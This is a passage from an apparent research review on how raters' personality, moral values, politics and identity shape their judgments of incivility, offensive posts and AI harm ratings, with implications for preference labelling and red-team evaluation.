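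The wording of the question also mattered. When respondents rated how "not normal" an attack was, only populist attitudes and authoritarian aggression were still associated with significantly lower scores. A narcissistic respondent might think an insult is less wrong than other people do but still know that it is unusual.

These results are compatible with Sydnor's. Of the traits Vargiu and colleagues measured, aggressiveness is probably the closest to conflict-approaching, and scoring one standard deviation higher on it goes with a difference of 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. A survey could easily miss an effect that small. Together, the two lines of research suggest that personality has little influence on whether people see an insult as uncivil.

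Perceived incivility also explains only part of why people think less of a speaker. Respondents rated their feelings towards each candidate from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The strength-first candidates lost 6.2 points, and candidates in the uncivil races lost 4.9. A statistical analysis attributed about half of each loss to perceived incivility, though it relied on ratings people gave at the same sitting. If people react similarly to AI outputs, adding toxicity scores to a preference dataset would explain some of the choices between a rude and a polite answer but leave out other reasons for disliking the rude one.

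### Moral values and the neutral comparison

In *How Moral Value Commitments Shape Responses to Political Civility and Incivility*, Walter and Lipsitz (2021) gave 1,789 Americans a short written account of a debate between two Senate candidates. Each respondent read one version, in which the challenger praised his opponent, treated him neutrally, or insulted and belittled him. Respondents reported their negative emotions (anger, worry and disgust) and positive emotions on scales from 0 to 100.

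On average, respondents rated the civil version 76 out of 100 for civility, the neutral one 68 and the uncivil one 33. Negative emotion averaged 21 for the civil version, 24 for the neutral one and 49 for the uncivil one. Respondents noticed the civil version's extra courtesy, which raised positive emotion from 47 to 56 compared with the neutral version but did not significantly reduce negative emotion. By analogy, raters may reward an assistant for warmth because they enjoy it, even if they have no complaint about a plain answer.

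Walter and Lipsitz then looked at moral foundations. They averaged concern for harm and fairness into an "individualising" score, and loyalty, authority and purity into a "binding" score. They expected incivility to trouble people with high individualising scores more, because such people see society as a collection of equals who owe each other respect. They argue that rudeness from a superior is unpleasant but doesn't threaten a hierarchy.

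Each extra point of individualising concern increased the effect of incivility (compared with the neutral version) on negative emotion by 9.65 points and changed its effect on positive emotion by −7.26 points. Binding scores did not significantly change the effect of incivility.

Two people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of individualising concern, who are 2.5 points apart, illustrate what the 9.65 means. After the uncivil debate, the second person's predicted negative emotion is 52, only 6 points above the first person's 46. After the neutral debate, the coefficients imply that the second person feels about 18 points less negative emotion than the first. Rudeness therefore adds roughly 15 points for the first person and 39 for the second, and most of that difference arises because people with strong individualising values were calmer about the neutral debate.

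This shows how much the comparison text matters. A researcher who showed people only the uncivil debate would conclude that these values hardly affect their negative feelings. A preference label depends on the difference between two answers, so the 24-point difference in the effect of rudeness would be more relevant. But nobody in the experiment read both versions, so applying the figure to a rater who compares two answers requires another inference.

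The values also left most of the variation in people's emotions unexplained. The statistical model explained 28 per cent of the variation in negative emotion, and only 30 per cent when the effect of the debate was allowed to vary with people's values. The individualising and binding scores were strongly correlated, at 0.67, which makes their effects harder to separate.

After the neutral debate, people with high binding scores reported both more negative and more positive emotion than others. This may be because they tend to give higher numbers to any question, which would be a difference in how they use the scale, much like rater severity.

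### Kinds of rudeness, agreeableness and gender

In a book chapter on perceptions of incivility in public discourse, Kenski, Coe and Rains report a survey about online comments. They compared civil comments with five uncivil kinds: name-calling, vulgarity, accusations of lying, aspersion, and pejoratives about how someone speaks. They concluded that the public doesn't divide incivility into the dimensions that scholars study. If a developer gives raters a separate box for each kind of rudeness, the raters may therefore need training to use the boxes as intended.

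People agree more about some kinds of incivility than others. In one survey of students, over 80 per cent considered slurs and threats of harm very uncivil, but fewer than 40 per cent said the same of interruptions and character attacks. The remark about the ten-year-old is closer to a character attack than to a slur, so raters would probably disagree about how uncivil it is. Raters could agree closely on a toxicity dataset full of slurs, but their agreement might be a poor guide to how they would judge sneering replies from an assistant.

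Other work by the same three researchers links agreeableness to stronger reactions to incivility. This is consistent with Sydnor's findings, but neither result shows which of the two traits is responsible.

The evidence on gender is less direct. Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2022), in *Gender inequality in incivility*, studied reactions to everyday breaches of public order in Spain, such as leaving a dog's mess on the pavement or damaging street furniture. In a study of 144 people, women judged the offenders more harshly than men did, especially when the offender was a woman. The difference may reflect a stricter view of public behaviour in general, and it doesn't establish that women would score an insulting chatbot more harshly.

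### Rudeness in reply to rudeness

Red-team testers often provoke a model on purpose, so a rater may have to judge an insult that the tester invited. *Study finds retaliatory incivility is judged less harshly than instigatory incivility* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes five experiments on how people judge provoked rudeness. Merrick Osborne and colleagues ran the experiments with 848 participants in total and published them in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*.

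In the first experiment, 135 Reddit users imagined that a regular contributor to a forum they cared about had posted something rude. They were about seven times as likely to upvote the rude post if it replied to someone who had been rude first. Hockey and baseball fans were similarly lenient towards a player who hit back at the other team.

In an experiment with 185 employees, participants thought better of a colleague who was rude back to an instigator than of the instigator. But they judged a colleague who, after being treated rudely, was rude to an uninvolved third person about as harshly as an instigator.

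The last experiment tested whether people admire retaliators or merely dislike them less than instigators. Its 240 participants read an email exchange at an invented company and rated both employees on scales from negative to positive. They rated employees who answered rudeness with rudeness higher than those who started it, but still below the midpoint. They rated civil replies highest and generally preferred neutral replies to rude ones.

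*Two Wrongs Is What Makes It More Right*, a preprint of this research, makes the bolder claim that retaliation can be "a surprising path to social rewards". The preprint draws on experiments and more than two million Reddit comments. The last experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that people punish retaliation less than they punish starting a quarrel.

Vargiu and colleagues found no effect of retaliation, but they tested it differently. Their candidates said they were responding to attacks, which respondents never saw. They also measured mainly how uncivil the reply was, while Osborne and colleagues measured how virtuous the person seemed and how much status he deserved. People may well consider a provoked insult just as rude as an unprovoked one but forgive it more easily.

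For red-teaming, this suggests that a rater who reads the whole conversation would be more forgiving than one who reads only the model's last message. The attack success rate could then depend on how much of the conversation raters see, even if the model behaved identically. Raters comparing two replies should still usually prefer the polite one, because people preferred civil replies even after provocation. If an abusive user led the model to insult somebody else, raters would have little reason to be lenient.

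A model may not get the same leniency as a person. Osborne and colleagues explain their results partly by suggesting that retaliation can look like standing up to a wrongdoer or defending a member of the group. Many raters may not think a program can be wronged, so they would see nothing for it to retaliate against. Leniency could also be a mistake if the test measures whether the model stays civil under abuse. A developer can prevent that mistake by stating in the instructions that provocation doesn't excuse a rude reply.

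### From politicians and television to a machine

No published experiment seems to have asked people to judge polite and rude answers from the same chatbot and also measured their conflict orientation or agreeableness. Such an experiment would provide the most direct evidence. Tests of curt or rude chatbots that don't measure these traits could show how people react on average, but not which raters react more strongly.

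Sydnor's pattern appeared with cooking clips as well as political ones, so it doesn't seem to depend on caring about politics. This is the best reason to expect the same pattern with AI outputs. Walter and Lipsitz also show that rudeness affects people in writing, without raised voices or pointing fingers, since a short description was enough to double average negative emotion. It is less clear whether conflict orientation matters as much in writing, because Sydnor's emotional results come from video.

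A more serious difference is that participants in these studies watched or read about rudeness towards somebody else, which is easier to enjoy than rudeness towards oneself. The results may apply fairly well to raters who read a stranger's conversation with an assistant, because they are also spectators. But some raters write their own questions and then judge the replies, and even those who enjoy televised arguments may dislike a reply that insults them.

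People may also react differently to an insult from a machine than to one from a person. A politician's insult expresses contempt, and voters can hold it against him. Some raters may dismiss the same words from an assistant because nobody meant them, while others may blame the company that built it. Dismissing the insult would reduce the differences between raters, but blaming the company might not.

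There is a little evidence that people apply human social categories to beings that aren't human. In another experiment by Chen-Xia and colleagues, 153 Spanish students read about an alien from a society without genders. When the alien behaved uncivilly, the students rated it an average of 4.63 out of 7 for stereotypically masculine traits and 2.79 for feminine ones. But they had read that the alien's society had rules of coexistence, so the alien was more like a person than a chatbot is.

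Findings about expectations are also hard to carry over to AI assistants. Users are accustomed to polite assistants, so an insult from one might seem especially uncivil. But when Vargiu and colleagues made a similar prediction about politicians, their respondents did the opposite.

Finally, the participants in these experiments gave their own reactions, whereas paid raters may have guidelines, examples and a supervisor who checks their work. Temperament would affect ratings less under a guideline that treats every insult to a user as a fault than under one that has raters choose the better answer overall. Raters in the preference task also compare a rude answer directly with a polite one. Sydnor's participants and those of Walter and Lipsitz reacted to a single clip or text, and the two tweets that Vargiu and colleagues placed side by side were both rude. None of the participants had to decide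 how much accuracy or brevity would make up for an insult.

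## Surveys of annotators who label offensive human-written text

Sydnor's participants said how a clip made them feel, while annotators have the narrower job of scoring one post after another. From 2021 on, several teams had annotators do this job and also answer questions about their beliefs, values or personality. People had written all the posts, but the studies raised the question of how far a label depends on who gives it, which researchers now ask about AI outputs.

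### Political outlook and three kinds of post

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 American crowdworkers score the same 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, for example "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were vulgar but attacked nobody, for example a complaint about mosquito bites that included a swearword. The last five were in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans, and contained no prejudice or swearing.

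The workers then filled in seven attitude scales:

- support for people's freedom to say offensive things
- belief that hate speech harms its targets
- racist beliefs, such as the view that discrimination is no longer a problem in the United States
- traditionalism, meaning respect for elders, customs and duty
- language purism, the belief that there is a correct way to use English
- empathy, from a short version of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index
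- altruism, measured by how much people value equality and caring for the weak

The table shows how each scale correlated with workers' offensiveness scores. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts | African American English posts | Vulgar posts |
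|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech harms | +0.45 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
| Altruism | +0.38 | – | – |
| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.37 | – | +0.17 |
| Empathy | +0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | – | +0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.15 | – | +0.11 |

Conservative workers found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal workers did, but they found the vulgar posts more offensive. General strictness can't explain this, because every worker scored all 15 posts, and a stricter worker would have rated both kinds as more offensive. This is a clear trait-by-content interaction, in which the effect of a worker's politics changes direction with the type of post.

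Whether conservatives are stricter raters therefore depends on the dataset. Suppose half the failures in a safety test are racist outputs and the other half are merely crude. Replacing liberal raters with conservative ones might hardly change the number of failures but change which outputs fail.

Annotators' conservatism shares about 14 per cent of its variation with their scores for anti-Black posts, but only 3 per cent with their scores for vulgar posts.

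Empathy made a difference only for the anti-Black posts, plausibly because raters could feel for the people those posts attack, whereas a post that swears about mosquitoes has no victim. If so, empathic raters might give a lower rating to an assistant that insults its user but not to one that merely swears.

The evidence on African American English is weaker. In this first study, no attitude predicted how offensive workers found posts in that dialect. Racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with ratings of how racist the posts were, and the correlation between conservatism and those ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

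In a second study, closer to ordinary annotation work, Sap and colleagues took 571 posts from existing datasets and collected six scores for each, two from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black workers. The 173 workers answered one question per attitude instead of a full scale. This time conservatives rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist. But many of these posts contained swearwords or slurs, so some of the difference may be a reaction to vulgarity.

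In the second study, workers with racist beliefs again gave lower scores to anti-Black posts, but conservatism was no longer significantly associated with those scores, possibly because the sample was smaller. Still, the evidence for the full reversal between prejudice and vulgarity comes from the ten hand-picked posts in the first study.

### What political leaning stands for

In the first study, conservatism correlated with racist beliefs (0.70) and traditionalism (0.53). These attitudes could explain the reversal if racist beliefs lower the scores for anti-Black posts and traditionalism raises the scores for swearing. Sap and colleagues report a separate correlation for each attitude, so we can't tell from their figures which attitude is responsible for the differences in scores.

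Some of the correlations are also partly to be expected, because the survey questions overlap with the labelling task. For example, the scale on hate speech includes the statement "Offensive language is harmful to minorities". Agreeing with it partly answers the question of whether a post that demeans a minority is offensive.

Workers' attitudes were more closely related to their ratings than their race was. Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white workers rated them 3.59, a correlation of only about 0.1 between race and rating in this sample. Black and white workers didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, which the researchers had not expected.

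The offensiveness score averages two ratings, how offensive a post seemed to the worker and how offensive it could seem to anyone. The researchers combined them because they were so similar. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.86 across all posts, but 0.70 for vulgar posts. Some workers apparently didn't mind the swearing themselves but thought others might. A dataset that records only the average doesn't show this difference.

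### Measurement invariance

Sap and colleagues suggest that some workers may have called posts in African American English racist because they associate the dialect with Black people and consider any mention of race racist. If so, those workers use the word "racist" differently from everyone else, and a higher score from them would reflect how they understand the question rather than greater sensitivity to racism.

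Psychologists call the absence of this problem measurement invariance, meaning that a question works in the same way for different groups of people. They test for it by asking several questions about the same judgement. Suppose that a rater answers several questions about how violent a post is. A simple model of one answer is

$$\text{answer} = a + b \times v + e$$

where v is how violent the rater takes the post to be, b is how closely the answer follows that judgement, a is the level at which answers start, and e is noise. Researchers then check four conditions, each stricter than the one before:

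- Configural invariance: the same questions belong together in both groups.
- Weak invariance: b is also the same in both groups.
- Strong invariance: a is also the same.
- Strict invariance: the amount of noise is also the same.

To test a condition, the researchers fit one model that allows the groups to differ and another that does not. If the second model fits significantly worse, the condition fails.

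Comparing the average judgements of two groups requires strong invariance. If older raters had a higher intercept (a) on the item "This post is a threat of an attack", they would give higher answers than younger raters even when both groups thought the post equally violent.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, applied these tests to hate speech. They collected 98 definitions of it, interviewed seven researchers and asked ten experts to sort the themes and write statements, which produced a list of 39. Then 170 people, mostly from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, used the statements to judge one hateful post and one neutral post. Sang and Stanton used the answers to remove statements that worked badly. The remaining 13 cover five aspects of a post, including its tendency to violence and whether it makes groundless accusations.

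For age, only strict invariance failed. The tests found no significant difference between younger and older raters in b (p = 0.36) or a (p = 0.82), but they found a significant one in noise (p = 0.00003). So one age group's answers varied more around its judgements. This doesn't show that older raters found the hateful post more or less hateful than younger raters did, or that they understood the statements differently.

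Sang and Stanton conclude that older people express different beliefs about violent content, but their test can't show this. The evidence against differences in a or b is also weak, because 143 of the 170 raters were aged 18 to 33 and the other 27 are too few to rule out such differences.

They also measured the Big Five traits with a ten-item questionnaire, only two items per trait, and split raters into a high and a low half on each. For every trait, invariance failed on at least one aspect of hate speech. For agreeableness, it failed on groundless accusations (p = 0.042) and on signs that the writer fears or dislikes a group (p = 0.018). With five traits and several aspects, though, a few results this strong would turn up by chance.

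For conscientiousness and violence, strong invariance failed narrowly (p = 0.047), which hints that conscientious raters may choose a different number for the same judgement. These tests don't show which group gave harsher ratings. Dividing raters at the median also discards information, since two people with nearly the same personality score can land in opposite halves.

The study's method is more useful than its findings about age or temperament. The method needs several questions about the same judgement, so a developer who uses a single tick box for "toxic" can't apply it. If conflict-avoidant raters tick the box more often, the developer won't know whether they see more toxicity or use the word more broadly.

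### Personality types and hate speech

A later survey did compare how often people with different personalities label tweets as hate speech. For *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) recruited 293 students and staff through a university mailing list. Each respondent labelled 20 tweets as hate speech or not. The original dataset had classed ten of the tweets as hate speech and the other ten as offensive but not hateful.

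Respondents then reported their type on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types by combining four either-or categories, one of which is whether they decide by feeling or by thinking. Respondents of one type labelled 67.5 per cent of the tweets as hate speech, the highest rate of any type. All five types with rates above 60 per cent were feeling types. Of the three types with rates below 50 per cent, two were thinking types and one was a feeling type.

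Yuan and colleagues conclude that personality systematically affects these judgements, but they report no significance test with the survey results. The 293 respondents were spread over 16 personality types, an average of 18 per type, so a few strict respondents could change a type's position. Every tweet was offensive, so the survey can't distinguish people who are sensitive to hate from people who say yes readily.

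The instrument is a further weakness, and the researchers concede its "limited psychometric validity". It sorts people into categories on traits that vary by degree, so someone who leans very slightly towards feeling counts the same as someone who leans strongly. When the researchers told language models to play the 16 types, they found the opposite tendency, with thinking types more inclined to answer yes.

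The survey adds a little support to the idea that warm, emotionally responsive people apply the label more often, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much more often.

### Moral concerns in 21 countries

Sap's workers were all American. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 online comments on a five-point scale from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. The study was conducted in English because global crowdworkers often label English text, and all participants reported being fluent.

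People in the Arab countries gave the highest average score, 1.19 on a scale starting at 0. The lowest average was 0.80, in both Oceania and the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Half the participants received a written definition of extremely offensive language. Among them, the differences between regions were somewhat smaller but still significant.

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 2.9 per cent for differences between countries and 0.7 per cent for differences between regions.

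To explain these differences, the researchers used a newer, 36-item version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Only care and purity helped to explain why regions differed. Care is concern about causing people physical or emotional harm, and purity is concern about bodily and spiritual degradation.

The researchers then split each person's care score into two parts, the average for the person's country and the person's distance from that average. They did the same for purity. The table shows how much a one-point difference in each part changed the offensiveness score.

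| Moral concern | Person's distance from the country average | Country average |
|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.14 (p < 0.001) | +0.27 (p = 0.087) |
| Purity | +0.05 (p < 0.001) | +0.05 (p = 0.530) |

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues conclude that people's own values matter more than the norms of their country. The coefficient for a country's average care is about twice the one for individuals, so the coefficients alone don't support this conclusion. But the country coefficient is imprecise because it is based on only 21 countries. Average care also differed little between regions, with most people everywhere scoring high, while people within a country differed much more. National averages could therefore explain little.

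The 39.5 per cent covers everything that makes one rater's scores generally higher than another's, including severity and habits in using a scale, so moral values account for only part of it. The contribution of care seems small. If people's care scores had a standard deviation of one point, which is probably too high, care would account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in offensiveness scores. By this rough calculation, a person's concern for care predicts their offensiveness scores less well than their country does.

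The researchers chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them. This was a sensible way to study disagreement, but it probably makes individual differences look larger than they would in a random sample.

The care result fits Walter and Lipsitz's finding on concern for harm and fairness, while the small effect of purity has no counterpart in their experiment. But their experiment included a neutral debate for comparison, whereas the coefficients for care and purity are averages over all the comments. People with high care scores might simply rate every comment slightly higher.

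### Pools of raters chosen by identity

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) grouped American raters by identity into three pools: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identify as neither. All three pools labelled the same 25,500 comments from news sites, with five raters from each pool for every comment. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither group.

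On average the pools differed little. The control pool's odds of giving a harsher toxicity rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The gaps were wider for threats, where the odds ratios were 0.82 relative to the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 relative to the African American pool. But the control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to apply the insult label.

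Small average differences between groups can hide large differences on single comments. One person wrote, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family". Four out of five control raters called this toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal human behaviour, and all the LGBTQ raters but none of the control raters called it toxic. The LGBTQ raters seem to have paid attention to what the writer meant, while the control raters may have responded to whether the comment contained alarming words.

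The average toxicity scores of a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-step scale for 12 per cent of comments. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, because an average of five ratings is unstable. Comparing two random groups of five from the same pool would show how many gaps to expect by chance.

Goyal and colleagues also found that 71 per cent of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the groups, compared with about half of those with no gap. They recommend specialised pools for such comments. Two thirds of all the comments mentioned one of the groups by design, which makes the contrast less striking.

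Raters in the LGBTQ pool may have recognised hostile phrases because people had used those phrases against them, because they knew how their community talks, or because of their politics. The study had no questionnaire about raters' beliefs or experience of abuse, so it can't separate these explanations.

### From labels to classifiers

Companies train classifiers on labels like these to score text automatically. The Perspective API, for example, is a widely used commercial system that rates comments for toxicity. If its training labels reflect certain raters' views, its scores should match those raters' judgements better than other raters' judgements.

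Sap and colleagues ran a pilot test of this with their 571 posts. For anti-Black posts, the system's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of workers who scored above average on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the other workers (p = 0.056). They infer that the system underestimates anti-Black toxicity as the first group does. But a correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a harsh rater's scores can correlate perfectly with a lenient rater's.

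Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found in their 21-country data that the Perspective API's scores agreed slightly more with the ratings of people who scored high on care. This may be because both the system and people who care more about harm tend to give high scores.

Goyal and colleagues had three sets of labels for the same comments, so they could test the effect of labels more directly. They trained one classifier on each set and measured how well each classifier separated toxic from harmless text. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

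| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| HateCheck (hate speech test cases) | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.664 |
| Civil Comments (news comments) | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ labels was the best of the three on two tests and the worst on the third. These tests can't show which raters are right, because the test sets were themselves labelled by other people. A classifier may do badly on Civil Comments because the raters who labelled its training data see something that the original Civil Comments annotators missed.

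The raters' views did affect how classifiers scored individual comments. One comment supported LGBTQ people and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The classifier trained on the control group's labels gave it a toxicity score of 0.52, while the one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels gave it 0.12. But labels from one minority group didn't always improve the scoring of text about another. Compared with the control classifier, the one trained on African American raters' labels was better at recognising harmless sentences that contain the word "Muslim" but worse at recognising those that contain "gay" or "queer".

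This is the strongest evidence in these studies that changing the raters changes the model, because the comments stayed the same. But each of the three classifiers was trained only once, and AUC can vary slightly by chance between training runs.

### Causes, AI outputs and other raters

As in Sydnor's experiments, nobody assigned the traits at random, so a rater's education, home region or familiarity with a dialect could affect both her attitudes and how she scored the posts. Participants in the studies by Sap, Mostafazadeh Davani and Yuan also labelled the posts before answering questions about themselves, so the labelling may have influenced their attitude scores. For example, someone who had just read five racist posts might have agreed more readily that racism is still a problem.

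The sizes of these effects won't transfer directly to AI outputs. Sap's first study used posts chosen to be pure examples of prejudice, dialect or vulgarity. A typical answer from an assistant contains none of these, so it would give raters with the same attitudes much less to react to. The direction of the effects changes with the kind of content, and this pattern seems more likely to carry over than any particular correlation because it depends on what people object to. Li and colleagues placed raters of requests to an AI assistant on a political scale, so their study can test the political effect in a setting closer to AI outputs.

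These samples also don't represent everyone who judges AI outputs. Sap and colleagues had to make a special effort to recruit Black and conservative workers, because workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk are mostly white and lean liberal. The raters in Goyal's pools were all aged 18 to 35 and had passed a screening test, and Yuan's respondents came from a university. Sap and colleagues asked workers for their own opinions, and they note that earlier teams who gave annotators detailed definitions, or picked them for their liberal views, may have got more uniform labels. But other researchers found bias against African American English in some of those datasets, which suggests that raters can agree and still share a bias.

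## Studies in which many people rate the same AI material

In most annotation projects, each rater sees a different part of the data, and each item gets only three to five scores. If one rater scores more harshly on average than another, she may be stricter or may have received worse outputs. A few projects have asked dozens of people to score the same AI material, and some of these used a fully crossed design, in which every rater scores every item.

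Suppose two raters score how harmful the same 150 requests are, from 0 to 100, and one averages 60 and the other 50. The ten-point gap must come from the raters, because the requests were the same. Each request's average score can also be compared with the others', because the same people scored every request.

Because every rater scores multiple kinds of content, the design also separates a rater's general strictness from a stronger reaction to one kind, such as violence.

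A crossed design still can't separate a rater's view of a particular request from an accidental error, because each rater scores each request only once. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the same person to rate the same request again. Crossed designs are also expensive, so they usually cover few items, and any finding about a kind of content is based on few examples.

### Harm ratings of 150 requests

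In *PluriHarms*, a fully crossed study by Li and colleagues, 100 American raters each scored the same 150 requests to an AI assistant, for a total of 15,000 ratings.

Most of the requests were chosen to be borderline. The researchers took 5,692 requests from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly harmful. In one set about firearms, the mildest version is a question about how to buy a gun legally, the middle one is about whether private sales are really untraceable, and the last is a request for a guide to smuggling weapons. Other models tagged the 62,612 results with the harmful actions, effects and human values involved. A search program then picked 150 requests that covered these features, with a target of 64 per cent at the three central levels of the scale and 2 per cent at the two extremes.

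People's ratings broadly followed the intended levels, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle range. One of the most divisive requests was for the objects that academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm.

The raters also answered 60 questions about themselves. These included the scales for moral foundations, values, empathy and imagination described earlier, and a survey of how much they knew about AI. Li and colleagues turned the answers into 21 psychological scores and then used factor analysis, which groups scores that tend to rise and fall together, to reduce them to three:

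- a preference for power and authority over universalism and benevolence
- a prosocial and open-minded outlook, which combines empathy, concern for harm and fairness, imagination and knowledge of AI
- a preference for tradition over pleasure and stimulation.

This makes the statistics easier to manage, but the effect of empathy is no longer estimated separately. If people who score high on the second factor rate requests differently, it could be because they feel for victims or because they know what chatbots can do.

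A regression then tested these three factors together with ten demographic measures, including politics and online habits. Frequent social media users and people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings. Men gave lower ratings than women, and more educated and more liberal raters also gave lower ratings. Ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion had no significant effect of their own.

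Together the traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in the ratings. Adding interactions between traits, such as politics combined with experience of toxicity, raised this to 6.9 per cent. In a separate model, features of the requests explained 27.3 per cent. Requests involving child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those tagged with psychological or social harm got lower ratings than their other features would predict. A model with both traits and request features explained 30.7 per cent.

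The significance tests for the traits call for some caution because the model, although it allowed for differences between requests, had no term for the individual rater. It therefore treated 150 scores from one person almost as if 150 people had given them. With only 100 raters, some traits will match the differences between raters' average scores by chance. Ten columns of random numbers would, on average, explain about a tenth of those differences. If the differences made up a fifth of all the variance, chance alone would account for about 2 per cent of the total, nearly as much as the traits explained.

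The 6.9 per cent figure is even less reliable, because thirteen traits form 78 pairs, and searching that many pairs in a sample of 100 people will find some that fit by chance. The directions of these links are still worth testing in a new sample, particularly that of the link with online toxicity, which was among the strongest.

Li and colleagues also looked for interactions between rater traits and content. These matter most for preference labels, because a rater's general strictness affects both outputs equally and doesn't change which one they prefer. They list 21 significant interactions, all small. The table gives examples, with effects measured in standard deviations of the ratings.

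| Rater trait | Feature of the request | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for power and authority | Sexual content | +0.036 |
| Preference for power and authority | Child harm | −0.033 |
| Being straight | Child harm | +0.034 |
| More liberal | Child harm | +0.032 |
| Older | Psychological harm | −0.026 |
| Being straight | Discrimination | −0.022 |

The fourth row means that child harm raised liberal raters' ratings slightly more than conservative raters' ratings. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible on a 100-point scale, 0.032 would be about one extra point when a rater one standard deviation more liberal than average judged a request one standard deviation higher on child harm.

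The 13 traits and 64 request features form 832 possible pairs, so some of the 21 interactions are probably due to chance. The model with these interactions explained 30.0 per cent of the variance, no more than the model without them. There is little sign that the measured traits strongly change which kinds of content a rater objects to, at least for requests like these.

This doesn't rule out a larger effect for hostile answers, because the raters saw only requests and the study left out conflict orientation and every Big Five trait except imagination.

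### What a small share of variance can and can't do

The variance explained, or R², is the variance of the scores a model predicts divided by the variance of all the scores:

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{variance of predicted scores}}{\text{variance of all scores}}$$

Because variance is measured in squared points, 2.3 per cent of it can still mean a difference of several points between raters. The square root of 0.023 is about 0.15, so if the ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the predictions from traits have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A rater whose traits put her one standard deviation above average would be expected to score requests 4.5 points higher than an average rater.

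The denominator of this fraction, the total variance in ratings, depends on which items the researchers chose. Suppose traits always move scores by 4.5 points. In a study that mixes questions about the weather with questions about trafficking, the ratings might have a standard deviation of 35 points, and traits would explain 1.7 per cent of the variance. In a study with only borderline requests, the standard deviation might be 25 points, and the same traits would explain 3.2 per cent. Li and colleagues similarly say that the share for traits is limited by design, because most of the variation arises between requests.

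A shift of 4.5 points can also change a verdict. Suppose a developer blocks any request that more than half of the raters score above 50, and scores for a single request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25. If a request averages 50, half of the raters in an average pool score it above 50. That share rises to about 57 per cent in a pool whose traits raise every score by 4.5 points, and falls to about 43 per cent in a pool whose traits lower every score by the same amount. The developer would block the request with the first of these pools and allow it with the second. But if a request averages 90, about 96 and 92 per cent of raters in the two pools would score it above 50, so the developer would block it with either pool.

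The effect is still small in other respects. Two pools rarely differ by nearly that much in their average traits. If one pool's traits were a fifth of a standard deviation above average, the share of scores above the line would rise only from 50 to about 51 per cent. Traits also predict an individual rater's scores poorly. A person whose traits were a standard deviation above average would differ by 9 points on average from someone a standard deviation below, but in this example two people with identical traits would often differ by 25 points or more on the same request.

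How often verdicts change also depends on how many items are borderline. *PluriHarms* has an unusually large share of borderline items because the researchers selected for them, whereas most requests people send to an assistant are presumably clear-cut.

The 2.3 per cent figure covers only the traits that the researchers measured, so comparing it with 27.3 per cent does not show that the request matters twelve times as much as the person. The roughly 70 per cent that neither traits nor request features explain includes strictness unrelated to those traits, individual views about particular requests, qualities of the requests that the tags missed, and chance. When a check replaced the tags with a language model's internal representation of each request, the text explained up to 39 per cent.

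### Safety ratings of conversations with a chatbot

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) came before *PluriHarms* and, unlike it, asked raters to judge a chatbot's output. Raters read up to five turns of a conversation in which someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply, then judged its last reply. This makes the task close to a red-team judgement.

The dataset has two parts. In the smaller part, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings from 104 of these raters. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of raters across three age groups and four ethnic groups. In the larger part, 173 raters from the United States and India each judged some of 990 conversations, and every conversation got 60 to 70 ratings.

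Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about each reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A "yes" to any question made the overall rating "unsafe". By this rule, a third of the ratings in the smaller part were unsafe and just over 60 per cent were safe.

The rule can magnify small differences in strictness. Suppose a rater judging a harmless reply wrongly says yes to each question 2 per cent of the time. If her errors were independent, she would call the reply unsafe about 28 per cent of the time. A rater with a 4 per cent error rate would do so about 48 per cent of the time. Real answers are not independent, so the actual effect is probably smaller, but a test with many chances to object will still tend to separate strict raters from lenient ones.

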